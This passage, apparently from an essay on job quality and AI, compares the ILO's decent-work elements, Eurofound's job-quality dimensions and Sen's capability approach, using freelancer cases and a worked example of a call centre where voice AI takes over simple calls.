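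Suppose two translators both spend 40 hours a week correcting AI translations, for the same pay and under the same contract. One has savings and several other clients, so she can turn down a job with an impossible deadline. The other has rent due on Friday and no other client. Their working conditions and their scores on most of the ILO's elements are the same, but the first translator is much freer than the second.

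People also differ in what they can do with the same resource. Sen calls the reasons "conversion factors", and they include family duties, the cost of living and the quality of public services. A mother of two in Latif's study said remote work was life-changing and worth the risk of having no guaranteed income. The same flexibility would mean less to someone with no children and a short commute.

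Social security is a harder case. Another freelancer, Clara, said that a traditional job would pay her 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month for ten-hour days, when her rent alone was 25,000. In her best year on the platforms, she bought a plot of land without a loan. The traditional job might do better on the social security part of the ILO's list, because it could come with a pension and health insurance. Clara valued the money more, partly because she could decide how to use it. Her choice makes sense, but it depends on having good years. A freelancer who falls ill in a bad year has neither savings nor insurance. Latif accepts that leaving people to protect themselves widens the gap between those who can negotiate and those who can't.

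Jean-Michel Bonvin, whose work Latif draws on, applies the capability approach to employment. He uses "capability for work" to mean the freedom to choose, refuse, shape or leave a job, and "capability for voice" to mean the freedom to express a preference and have it count when others make decisions. Applied to AI, these concepts suggest asking workers whether they could refuse to use a tool without losing their job, and whether anyone would change a target if they objected to it. Few surveys include these questions.

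### Why people may rate a poor job well

Sen also warned against taking people's satisfaction at face value, because they adapt their preferences to poor circumstances ("adaptive preferences"). A worker who has only known worse jobs may be content with a bad one. Burchell and colleagues point out that job satisfaction is often lower in rich countries than in poor ones, and that women sometimes report more satisfaction than men with objectively better conditions. They conclude that satisfaction is unsuitable for comparing job quality.

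AI could make this problem worse. If it reduces openings for young office workers, those who have jobs may value them more because they have worse alternatives. A survey might then show satisfaction rising in occupations exposed to AI while pay, hours and workload stayed the same. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that AI had improved the work.

What workers say should still count. Clara knew something about both jobs when she preferred one of them, and an outsider with a checklist would need a good reason to overrule her. Latif suggests using both kinds of evidence. Workers' accounts can show which available job is better for them, and an external standard can show whether even that job is good enough.

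*Human Development and Decent Work* argues that the ILO should have built its concept of decent work on the capability approach from the beginning, as the United Nations did with human development. The ILO often promoted decent work by saying it would also make firms more productive. The capability approach would have given the ILO an ethical argument that did not depend on profits.

But a better theory would not have solved the measurement problem. A researcher can observe the job someone has, but not the jobs they could have taken. The Human Development Index started with life expectancy, literacy and national income per person, so it measured what people had achieved rather than how free they were. Sen at first doubted that one number could summarise something so complex. Sehnbruch has since helped develop a measure of the quality of employment for nine Latin American countries. *The Quality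 of Employment in Latin America* describes good employment as important for people's capabilities, as well as their incomes.

### A call centre after AI takes the easy calls

The choice of framework can change how a job is judged. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes how voice AI in Indian call centres increasingly handles password resets, order queries and payment reminders. People still take the calls that the AI can't resolve, such as those in which a customer raises several problems and switches between languages. The AI is cheaper per minute, according to price guides that come largely from the industry.

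Suppose 70 people at such a centre, like the helpdesk worker, lose all their simple calls to a chatbot, so each can now handle 35 difficult calls a shift instead of 20. The company raises pay by 3% and leaves hours and contracts unchanged. The table compares how these changes would appear under the ILO's elements and Eurofound's dimensions.

| Change | ILO | Eurofound |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises by 3% | Adequate earnings: better | Earnings: better |
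| No easy calls between the hard ones | No matching element | Work intensity: worse |
| More angry callers | No matching element | Social environment and work intensity: worse |
| More varied problems to solve | At most, more job training | Skills and discretion: better |
| The centre needs fewer staff | Employment opportunities: worse | Only as fear of job loss among those who stay |

If the company kept everyone by taking on more customers, the ILO's list would show a slight improvement, because pay rose and nothing else on the list got worse. Eurofound's list would show a mixed result, and many of the staff would probably say that the job had become harder. Eurofound's data give some reason to expect this, since people who deal directly with customers for at least a quarter of their time are more likely to suffer verbal abuse. Eurofound also counts handling angry clients as an emotional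 demand.

The verdicts change if the company has no new customers. The 70 workers used to handle 1,400 difficult calls a day. At 35 calls each, 40 people can now do the same work, so the other 30 lose their jobs. By the ILO's list, this is a serious loss of employment that a 3% pay rise can't make up for. Eurofound surveys only people who have work, and the 40 who remain would give much the same answers as before, apart from reporting more fear of losing their jobs. The ILO's framework is therefore better at detecting the harm to those who lose their jobs, although Eurofound's is better at detecting strain among those who stay.

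Neither would capture much about how meaningful the work is. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a study by Lauren Waardenburg of an organisation that automated its simple customer service tasks. Employees found the work more meaningful because they spent more of their time giving emotional support. They were also less satisfied, because the simple tasks had given them a break and the remaining work felt psychologically heavy. The capability approach gives a further reason for doubt about the 40 who stay. If other call centres have also cut their staff, a worker who finds the calls exhausting has nowhere else to go, and she may say in a survey that she is glad to have the job.

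The company could also give some of the easy calls back to its staff. If each person took 15 simple calls of four minutes and 30 difficult ones of 12 minutes, a shift would still last seven hours (15 × 4 + 30 × 12 = 420 minutes), and the centre would need 47 people instead of 40. The 40 who were staying anyway would be better off on Eurofound's measure of work intensity, while the main gain on the ILO's list would be the seven extra jobs.
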